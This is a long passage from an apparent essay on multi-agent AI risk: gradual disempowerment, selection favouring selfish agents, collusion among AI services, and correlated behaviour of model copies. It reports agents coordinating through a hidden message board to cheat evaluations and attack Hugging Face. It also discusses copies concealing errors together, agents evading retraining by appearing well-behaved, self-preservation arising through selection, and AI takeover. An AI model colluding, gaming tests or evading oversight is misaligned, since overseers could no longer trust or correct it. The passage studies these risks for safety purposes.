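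Even in the slow story, something has to stop people from taking back control. In a comment on the essay, Shulman warned that its wording leads readers to imagine a catastrophe without robot armies. On his reading, systems with badly chosen goals end up controlling military force that humanity can't defeat. Discussing a similar future on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he mostly meant AI systems, would oppose it.

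### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will also change what AI systems are like. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None requires genes, and AI agents could meet all three because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and copy the agents that perform best.

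Hendrycks expects this process to favor selfish agents. By selfishness he means behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. His example from nature is a parasitic fluke that, without any plan, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Similarly, suppose one AI agent is easy to switch off and another is entangled in a company's daily operations. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so later agents will tend to resemble the second. Selection can thus produce the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted, even if no system reasons that it needs to survive.

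Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general mathematical description of evolution. If z is a trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average, the equation is:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄

The first term measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more copies. The second measures how the trait changes during copying. Hendrycks imagines that some companies will tell their agents not to break the law, while others will tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. Suppose the two kinds of agent start out equally common, but companies copy the lax agents 10 percent more often in each generation. After 50 generations, the lax agents will outnumber the strict ones by about 117 to one (1.1^50).

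Developers could prevent this through the second term. If they find and retrain a fifth of the lax agents in each generation, the ratio of lax agents to the original strict ones is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 each time, so lax agents die out. The argument therefore depends on whether selection will work faster than correction. Hendrycks gives reasons to think it will. AI generations could eventually last minutes, and agents that only appear to behave well would escape retraining. He concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

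His historical evidence is weaker. He notes that engineers could inspect the rules that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed, while its successors learned to play in ways that are hard to interpret. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but a program that is hard to interpret isn't necessarily selfish. He also uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and more reliable browsers, so selection there mostly favored what people wanted. Selection would favor harmful agents only where the buyer can't see the harm or doesn't bear it.

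### Institutions that no longer need people

The argument that assumes least about individual AI systems is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people in order to function. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply because the systems need their work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because firms need their labor.

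States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. Cultures have also depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI does the work, pays the taxes through its owners' profits, staffs the security forces and spreads the ideas, all these forms of dependence weaken at once. Kulveit and colleagues say that this could happen even if every AI system followed its local instructions exactly. AI would have to become a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role, but no system would have to seek power or even plan far ahead.

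Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the world's resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A healthy institution may not restrain a failing one, because institutions can corrupt each other, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people whom AI has put out of work, it gains power over them and no longer needs their taxes.

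This last point complicates a proposal in *Position* (2026), which urges governments to tax AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would pay for support, but it would also make governments more dependent on revenue from AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintended and involving many agents. According to the paper, much of the work of preventing it comes after AI is developed, and involves managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

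Later work also questions how gradual the process would be. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms choose how to combine people and machines. If firms mix the two, improvements in AI reduce the human share of their work smoothly. If firms are either all human or all machine, a small improvement can make machine production cheaper and suddenly wipe out the human firms. In that case, steady employment would be a poor sign of safety. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the loss could begin before AI replaces anyone, because people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants distort what these teams produce but the teams still win, important work will already reflect human values less well.

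### Would people let it happen?

The best objection is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Society in these scenarios slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although many movements in history have resisted or redirected new technologies. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize, and provoke others to organize against them. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds. Any of these could slow, reverse or divert the process.

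The complaint is somewhat unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that AI removes the means of resisting. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the workers, and a revolt is most dangerous to a government whose soldiers might join it. AI could also help the state predict and suppress unrest, and companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion. People or countries that held back from adopting AI would lose ground to others.

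This answer is convincing for the late stages but much less so for the early ones, when people still have their jobs, votes and places in the army. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, and disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining influence. The outcome therefore depends on whether people act while they still have leverage. They are likely to act if the early losses are obvious, such as mass unemployment, but less likely to if they are growing richer while their influence declines, since prosperity gives them little reason to organize. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before such AI arrives, and he doesn't claim that resistance would make the outcome safe.

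## The view that numbers add no new danger

Jedlička expects society to push back against a gradual catastrophe. Other skeptics doubt that spreading work over many AI systems creates a special danger at all. The optimists among them think a population of limited systems is easier to keep safe than one powerful agent, while the pessimists think limited systems never add up to anything strong enough to overpower humanity, so the real threat is a single strong system.

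### Services that check one another

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) presents the most detailed optimistic case. Drexler expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, such as translating text, designing machines and developing further services. Together, these services could do anything a general superintelligence could do, but no single system would need broad goals.

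Each service would have a task with limits in scope and time. Google's translation system has no aim beyond the sentence it is translating, and greater intelligence wouldn't give it one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is usually cited as a warning that a highly intelligent system can have odd goals, but Drexler points out that it can equally have small ones. For a task that ends in a minute, acquiring resources is a waste of effort. Optimization can also make a system safer, because developers who optimize a service for cost will tend to strip out any knowledge and planning that its task doesn't require.

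Drexler also denies that a set of such services would amount to one agent. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents, and rational agents often end up with results that all of them would like to change. Treating the services as a single agent would also ignore a user's option to ask one for a plan and a competing one to criticize it.

These checks work only if the services don't collude. According to Drexler, collusion is easier when the participants are few and similar, when they deal with each other repeatedly and can observe each other's actions, and when a plot can succeed without everyone joining it. Designers can reverse these conditions by having a variety of systems propose answers and others look for flaws, giving each system only the information it needs, and keeping it from remembering earlier tasks. As an invented example, suppose each of five critics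 misses a deceptive answer 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,100 cases (0.2^5). If they all miss the same answers, all five will miss it 20 percent of the time, the same rate as a single critic.

Some theorists object that very capable agents would all arrive at the same knowledge and way of making decisions, and so would behave as one. Drexler replies that agents this capable would also realize that some of their critics were unlike them, and would conclude that deception was too risky.

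Large numbers did not prevent collusion in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents coordinated across separate evaluation runs, as Shivam (2026) reported in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. But important parts of Drexler's proposal were missing, because the agents could leave messages for each other and an attack of this kind can succeed even if some agents stay out of it. The incident is a reason not to rely on numbers alone, though it didn't test well-designed checks. The evidence against Drexler would be much stronger if differently built systems with opposing tasks and no shared memory learned to cover for each other.

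Drexler expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, though he thinks engineers will be used to dealing with them. He also warns that linked services could develop unintended agent-like behavior, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ones. People could also build dangerous agents deliberately. For example, a system with internet access that was told to maximize the money in an account might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

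Drexler also accepts that a whole economy of services would tend toward self-preservation, better technology and more resources, because individual services have local incentives to pursue them. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", a word biologists use for a plant's growth toward light, and says that seeing a will in them would be like attributing one to the global economy. He is distinguishing optimization pressure from a goal. Critch's argument about competition requires only the pressure, so Drexler has a better answer to the fear that services will become an agent than to the fear that competition among them will cause harm.

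Four years later, in a follow-up to *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that the world so far resembled his model but that the lesson of large language models was "far from reassuring". He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one general model can provide many services and can also play the part of a dangerous agent if someone prompts it to. He concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. Using one model for many services also reduces the variety his checks depend on, although he thinks different training and prompts can restore it.

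### Institutions that absorb failures

Drexler's argument rests mainly on how engineers arrange AI systems, whereas the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base theirs on the society that uses the systems. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect adoption to lag decades behind technical ability, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. They also expect people and organizations to remain mostly in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

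For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence would make things much worse. In the rural food trade, a resilient council would need to notice quickly that deliveries had stopped, have another supplier ready, and have the authority to suspend a program. It wouldn't need to know whether the software "wanted" the villages empty. Having many limited systems could even help, because small failures would give institutions practice before a large one.

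Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome but don't estimate probabilities. Someone who shares Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe could agree with them about the median and still want stronger precautions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that adoption will be gradual, so pointing to gradual adoption does not answer their argument. They worry that institutions will gradually stop serving people, and institutions can protect people from failures only while they still serve them. The view that AI is a normal technology would therefore look much weaker if organizations kept giving AI systems more authority after serious failures, or if failures regularly spread through many organizations before anyone could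 contain them.

The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for each side. OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but it then investigated and published two technical reports. In response, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) urged all companies to rethink how they secure their agents. Institutions must learn from failures in this way to absorb them, so the incident will support the optimists only if companies change what they do.

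### Why weak agents may not add up to a strong one

The pessimists' case starts from the limits of committees. A well-known version is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work for which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI alignment. It describes a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. The company could have its best player choose the moves, but thousands of colleagues would add little, and it would still lose to the world champion. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large team of people who chose their moves together over the internet.

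Groups do much better when they can divide a task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But according to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee. If outwitting humanity also depends mainly on strategy, a crowd of mediocre planners would not be much more dangerous than one of them.

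Robert Miles, in the video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*, explains the difference as one between breadth and height. A team of specialists can be good at more things than any person, but it isn't necessarily better at any one of them than its best member. A team can also ask everyone for an idea and choose the best one. Miles models the quality of one person's ideas as a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the ideas are independent and the team always recognizes the best, its chosen idea will on average score about:

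| People in the team | Average score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

Miles quotes lower scores from his simulation, about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, which don't match the distribution he describes. But his main point, that each tenfold increase in team size adds less than the one before, holds either way.

Both assumptions overstate the team's ability. Colleagues often think alike, and so do copies of one AI model. If three quarters of the variance in the quality of ideas is shared by the whole team, the gains in the table shrink by half, and a team of 1,000 reaches only about 132. A team may also fail to recognize its best idea. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that a commentator first took for a mistake. Miles says a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected that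 move even if an employee had suggested it.

This second weakness matters less for AI agents whose work is easy to check. If 1,000 agents are looking for a way into a computer system, they don't need good collective judgment to pick the best attempt, because they can see whether each one works. The search is also easy to divide among them, as are some other dangerous tasks, such as sending each of a million people a message written to persuade them. Experiments have found that coordination has drawbacks for AI agents too, but these tasks require little of it.

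Grace raises a deeper problem for the pessimists, although she is arguing against the assumption that one very intelligent system could easily overpower humanity. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that many people accumulated and from institutions that let them work together. Even a scientist as gifted as John von Neumann couldn't have completed the Manhattan Project in an afternoon, since it took about 100,000 people several years.

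If Grace is right about the source of human power, a large population of AI systems that pool what they learn is a more plausible rival to humanity than a single brilliant one. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. But she expects them mostly to sell their work into the ordinary economy, where the proceeds would go to their human owners. In that case, the systems could transform the economy without accumulating power of their own.

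The pessimists' argument about depth also doesn't apply to Critch's scenario, because companies can destroy a water supply by competing for it without being cleverer as a group than they are separately. The argument does count against the idea that weak agents will combine into a brilliant strategist. That part of the argument would be wrong if groups of weaker models regularly beat the best single model at tasks that are hard to divide and whose results are hard to check. The broader claim that only strong systems are dangerous would be wrong if a group did enormous harm that no member was capable of planning.

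### Corporations as a test of the classic argument

Corporations are a natural test case because they can already do things that no person can. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the classic argument for AI risk. In this version, goal-directed behavior is profitable, so corporations will tend to have goals. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals people want, and one that cares only about revenue may serve its customers for a while and then use its influence to harm them. Corporations are also more capable than individuals, so they should gradually gain control of the future. By this reasoning, corporations should be about as frightening as superhuman AI, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem.

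Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are different because they consist of people, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. She answers that the classic argument should then include that difference as a premise. If corporations are safe because they are made of people, the danger from AI depends on the absence of that safeguard and doesn't follow from goals and capability alone. This demand is fair, and it is especially useful when applied to groups of AI systems, because they have some of a corporation's limits but not others.

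Some writers question whether corporations are capable enough for the comparison to be informative. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group. On this view, the record of corporations is somewhat reassuring about groups of similar capability, but is little guide to how a far more capable network would behave.

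The most important difference between companies and groups of AI systems is probably that companies depend on human staff. Tobacco companies did great harm, but Arbital points out that their employees would still object to a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. Executives can go to prison, and their own interests often conflict with the company's. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the legal risk would receive only part of the benefit. A group of AI systems with no human staff would lack these restraints. Developers can try to replace the restraints by training the systems to refuse harmful orders. The systems would still depend on people in other ways as long as the law barred them from owning property and people controlled the computers they ran on.

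Corporations and groups of AI systems also differ in speed. Miles compares a corporation to a computer disk sent by post, which carries a lot of data but takes days to arrive. A large company can do an enormous amount of work in a month, but it can't react faster than the people who make its decisions. He thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control corporations. Groups of AI systems could do as much work and also react in seconds. They would still have to wait for slow steps such as truck journeys, laboratory experiments or signatures, so regulators could deliberately keep some of those delays.

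Copying helps some groups of AI systems much more than others. A growing company has to recruit strangers with their own ambitions and teach them to work together. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that could instead add perfectly cooperative copies of itself whenever it obtained more computing power. A swarm of agents built on one model might come close to this. The programs in the rural food trade wouldn't, because they belong to rival firms and serve different ends. Copying also increases the amount of work a group can do more readily than the quality of its best thinking, so a swarm of weak agents would still face the same limit on strategy as a corporation.

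The last difference is that a corporation has to deal with competitors, governments and trading partners whose staff are as quick and clever as its own. Some of those governments are far more powerful than any corporation, and *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that we should consider their record as well. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized great power and caused disasters. The reply also suggests that corporations may look harmless partly because governments stop them from becoming more dangerous, for example by denying them nuclear weapons. Groups of AI systems would at first operate under the same governments, so they might look just as manageable, but their good behavior would be less reassuring if governments were also handing their own work to similar systems.

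## The view that many copies of one model act as one

Governments and the companies they regulate could use the same AI model for their work. The thousands of apparently separate systems they ran would then have the same weights and the same tendencies from training. According to the fourth view of groups of AI systems, such a population is closer to one decision-maker than to a crowd. Because its members have the same dispositions, they can act together without exchanging messages, much as travelers who consult copies of the same timetable turn up for the same train.

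Suppose every haulier in the rural food trade uses a program that runs on the same model, which tends to drop a route after two half-empty trips. The hauliers would all abandon a village in the same week without agreeing to. The council couldn't solve this by finding another haulier, because that haulier's program would turn the route down for the same reason.

AI systems can act alike for at least three reasons. Copies with the same weights respond similarly to the same input, even if they have no information about other copies. Agents that can see their peers' choices may imitate them, whichever model they run on. And a copy might reason that other copies will choose as it does, and take this into account in its own choice. Hiding agents' choices from each other would prevent imitation but not the other two.

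### What correlation does to large numbers

Statisticians can express partial sameness as an effective number. Suppose N systems each make a decision, and every pair of decisions has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the systems always choose alike. If σ² is the variance of one decision, the variance of the average decision is σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. The average of n independent decisions would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent systems that would be equally variable:

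n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 1,000 copies count as about 10 independent ones. A million copies also count as about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation | Effective number of 1,000 copies | Effective number of 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Correlation changes how failures are spread across occasions, but not their average number. If each of 1,000 copies fails on 1 percent of occasions, an average of ten fail per occasion. If the copies fail independently, the chance that more than half will fail at once is effectively zero. Now suppose that on one occasion in 1,000 an unusual input makes every copy fail, and otherwise each copy fails independently 0.9 percent of the time. The average is still about ten and the correlation is about 0.1, but the whole population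 now fails together once in 1,000 occasions.

The formula alone isn't enough to predict how often this will happen. If the failure rate instead varied smoothly between occasions, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, more than half the copies would fail together only about once in 20,000 occasions. A correlation measured on everyday errors is therefore a poor guide to mass failures, which may depend on a trigger that nobody has included in a test.

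Mass failures matter most where people rely on having a substitute. A village can manage if one haulier fails, but not if they all do. Correlation matters less when the failures just add up, as with small billing errors. Sameness also helps developers, who can correct a fault in every copy once they find it in one.

### How similar the mistakes are

Models with different weights can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it considered only the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers anyway. On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked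 among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they aren't values of ρ. Some questions may also have one especially tempting wrong answer, which could lead models with little else in common to choose it.

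Even so, similar mistakes can make a second opinion much less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, combined the answers of 15 models by majority vote. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The vote may have fallen short partly because weak models counted as much as the best one, but it would probably have done much better if the models' errors had been independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that an overseer can easily mistake this kind of failure for corroboration, because several reviewers reach the same conclusion and none reports a problem.

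Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent (0.75^20). Firms with perfect judgment would also have rejected many of the same unsuitable people, so not all of this difference is error.

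Copies of one model are even more alike. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. In one version, subjects earned a reward for giving the same answer as another subject of their kind. Two copies of a model matched 72 percent of the time on average, and two people 31 percent. In another version, the reward was for giving different answers. Copies still matched 27 percent of the time, but people only 3.5 percent. Copies matched less often when told to list many valid answers and pick one at random. Making the models' output more random also helped, but they remained worse than people at giving different answers.

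Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes similar behavior in longer tasks. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These coincidences were harmless, but in another experiment, where agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity, many of them set up programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

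These are striking examples rather than estimates of how often agents act alike. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on its models. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### How agents follow a majority

Imitation can lead agents to make the same choice even if they start out evenly divided. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, assigned each agent in a group one of two arbitrary letters, k or z. They selected one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current letter and asked it to choose a letter to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

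For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option approximately followed one equation:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, and tanh is a function with an S-shaped curve. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60 percent of the group support the first option, m is 0.2. With a β of 3, the next agent will then choose that option with a probability of 77 percent. Once support reaches 77 percent, the probability rises to 96 percent, so the majority keeps growing. With a β of only 0.5, the probability at 60 percent support is 55 percent, so the majority tends to shrink.

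A group quickly becomes unanimous if β is greater than about half the natural logarithm of its size. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

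Science Advances published this work in 2026, but the ten models tested date from 2023 to June 2024. The more capable models could generally agree in larger groups, so newer models may manage larger groups still. The agents also had an unusually strong reason to imitate each other, because they had nothing else to base a choice on. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the work had found only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation and was not evidence of teamwork on complicated jobs.

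It also matters that every agent could see the whole group. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that agents move together when they all react to the same population-wide signal, such as a list of trending posts. If each agent sees only its neighbors, the average opinion predicts the group's behavior less well. A platform's designers can therefore influence how much its agents imitate each other by deciding what to show them.

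In a later study, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of real opinions and nine models. Because models may prefer one opinion, they added a bias, h, to the equation:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

If the majority force is strong enough relative to the bias, a group can remain stuck in an opinion that its members would reject if they started from an even split. For example, if β is 2, the equation allows this even for a model that would choose its preferred opinion 74 percent of the time in an evenly divided group. In the experiments, groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B always came to favor renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever opinions they started with. On gender, they favored self-identification when they started evenly split, but usually stayed with classification by biological sex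 when nearly all of them started with that view.

A temporary intervention could have the same effect. The experimenters added 35 agents that always supported classification by biological sex to a group of 50 ordinary agents, then removed them. The ordinary agents kept the opinion they had adopted. The experimenters warn that "small numbers" of hostile agents could do this, but the added agents made up 41 percent of the group. They also call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of its usual preference, which doesn't necessarily mean it has done anything harmful.

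Agents can develop shared habits even if they never see the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, but its instructions didn't mention a wider population. With all four models tested, the group eventually settled on one letter, and groups of up to 200 agents did so too.

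Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no initial preference. Choosing between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 51 percent of the time, not significantly different from chance. But after it had tried M and then Q and failed to match both times, it chose M 85 percent of the time. After it had tried Q and then M and failed both times, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Asymmetries like this pushed groups toward M, but an auditor who tested only copies with no memory would have found no bias.

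A larger group can also behave differently from a smaller one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured what models chose given each possible memory and used the results to simulate much larger populations. Given a choice between the words "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This size was two agents for one combination of model and words but about 10,000 for another, so a test on a few dozen agents may not show how a larger group will behave.

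### Reasoning about one's copies

A prisoner's dilemma shows how copies could coordinate by reasoning about each other. Suppose two copies of a model must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other copy does, so the standard advice is to defect. But if the copies are certain to make the same choice, they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each. A copy that reasons from this fact will cooperate.

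This argument doesn't require the copies to be perfectly alike. If they make the same choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected score of 3p, and defecting has an expected score of p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating scores higher on average if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action would cause. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so each should defect. Evidential decision theorists think an agent should choose the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. They conclude that each copy should cooperate, because its cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too. Causal theorists object that this confuses a sign of a good result with a cause of one. Other theorists recommend cooperation because they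 think an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure will do wherever that procedure runs.

For safety, how models actually reason matters more than which decision theory is right. If two copies would both benefit from concealing an error, evidential reasoning could lead each to stay silent, even if they are kept separate and each would be rewarded for reporting the other.

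There is little evidence so far that models coordinate in this way. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were playing an identical copy and others that they were playing "another person". This substantially changed what the models wrote about the other player, but on average it made little difference to how often they matched. However, these games don't distinguish between the two theories, because players who want to match have no incentive to betray each other.

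Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores. Agents that reasoned correctly about their similarity would have been expected to keep cooperating. Anthropic doesn't report how many games this result is based on, but the result illustrates that identical agents can all make the same bad choice.

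### When one situation affects many copies

Anderson thinks the July attack on Hugging Face shows that a goal, such as a strong drive to score well on a test, can be dangerous even if it arises only in a particular context. Most versions of the classic argument, by contrast, concern a system that pursues a bad goal wherever it runs. If one instance becomes misaligned in a particular context, others in the same context probably will too, so Anderson expects a greater risk of "sudden turns" by large groups.

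Bad ideas could spread from one agent to another, but a shared environment could also affect many agents directly. For example, all the agents at an AI company might work on the same codebase. If a file contained text that set off bad behavior, every agent that read it could be affected, even if the agents never communicated. Weeks of good behavior would provide little reassurance if no agent had yet opened the file.

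This would undermine one common reason for thinking current systems are safe, which is that a model with no consistent hidden goal can't be waiting for a chance to act on one. Anderson points out that a context could still give many instances of such a model a bad goal at once. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family. The results on correlated errors suggest that this may help less than hoped. But those results concern wrong answers to exam questions and judgments about applicants, and a model that makes the same factual mistakes as another might still flag its misconduct.

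Anderson acknowledges that these correlated failures are less dangerous than coordinated scheming. Systems that all react to the same trigger may act when people can easily stop them, whereas schemers could wait for a better opportunity. The July attack also leaves the strength of the effect uncertain. The agents probably found the hidden message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the incident doesn't show how easily the same situation would have changed better-behaved agents.

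### Whether acting alike makes copies one agent

Copies of one model can make identical errors without sharing a goal. If 1,000 copies misread an invoice in the same way, they may do as much damage as if they had planned it together. But if engineers correct half of them, the other half won't work harder to make up the loss, whereas members of a group with a shared goal probably would.

Most plans also require members to do different things. A team breaking into a computer network may need one agent to search for weaknesses, another to write code and a third to watch for defenders. Copies that all choose the same job will get in each other's way, and experiments by Ballestero and colleagues suggest that copies struggle to avoid this without communicating. Messages or assigned roles can solve the problem, but then the copies are no longer coordinating through sameness alone. Sameness is most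 dangerous when a plan only requires every copy to do the same thing, for instance if every copy reviewing a company's code approves the same unsafe change.

Copies can even work against each other. When Anthropic gave three instances of one model incompatible tasks, the instances sabotaged each other's work. All three were disposed to complete their assigned task, but this shared disposition led them toward different outcomes.

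Copies would have much more reason to help each other if the model had a lasting goal for the world, such as keeping a particular company in business, because any copy's success would then serve every copy's goal. A million copies of such a model could come close to being the single powerful agent of the classic argument. Copies of a moderately agentic model share habits and weaknesses, but each copy's goal ends with its own task. They may still have a common interest if their tasks are similar, as when identical pricing agents working for rival sellers all earn more by keeping prices high.

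## How to tell whether a group has a goal

Identical pricing agents might keep prices high because they pursue high prices together, or because each has a habit that happens to produce them. Nobody could tell which by watching them on an ordinary day. Finding a goal that fits the agents' behavior doesn't settle the question, because some goal fits any behavior. For example, the agents maximize a score that is one for exactly what they did and zero for anything else. They also maximize a score that is five whatever they do. A stone at the bottom of a well maximizes scores like these too, so a useful test for goals must be one that the stone fails.

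### Whether a goal helps prediction

Dennett's intentional stance, the rule of attributing goals only where they help prediction, excludes both scores. The score that is always five rules out no behavior, so it predicts nothing. The tailored score fits past behavior perfectly, but we could write it down only after watching the agents, so it doesn't help predict what they will do next.

To turn this idea into a measurement, we need a rival prediction. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared the hypothesis that a system is an agent pursuing some goal with the hypothesis that it is merely a device that turns inputs into outputs. According to the summary in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), Orseau's team gave goals with simple descriptions a higher starting probability, and assumed that an agent takes the best action for its goal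 most of the time and a random one otherwise. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

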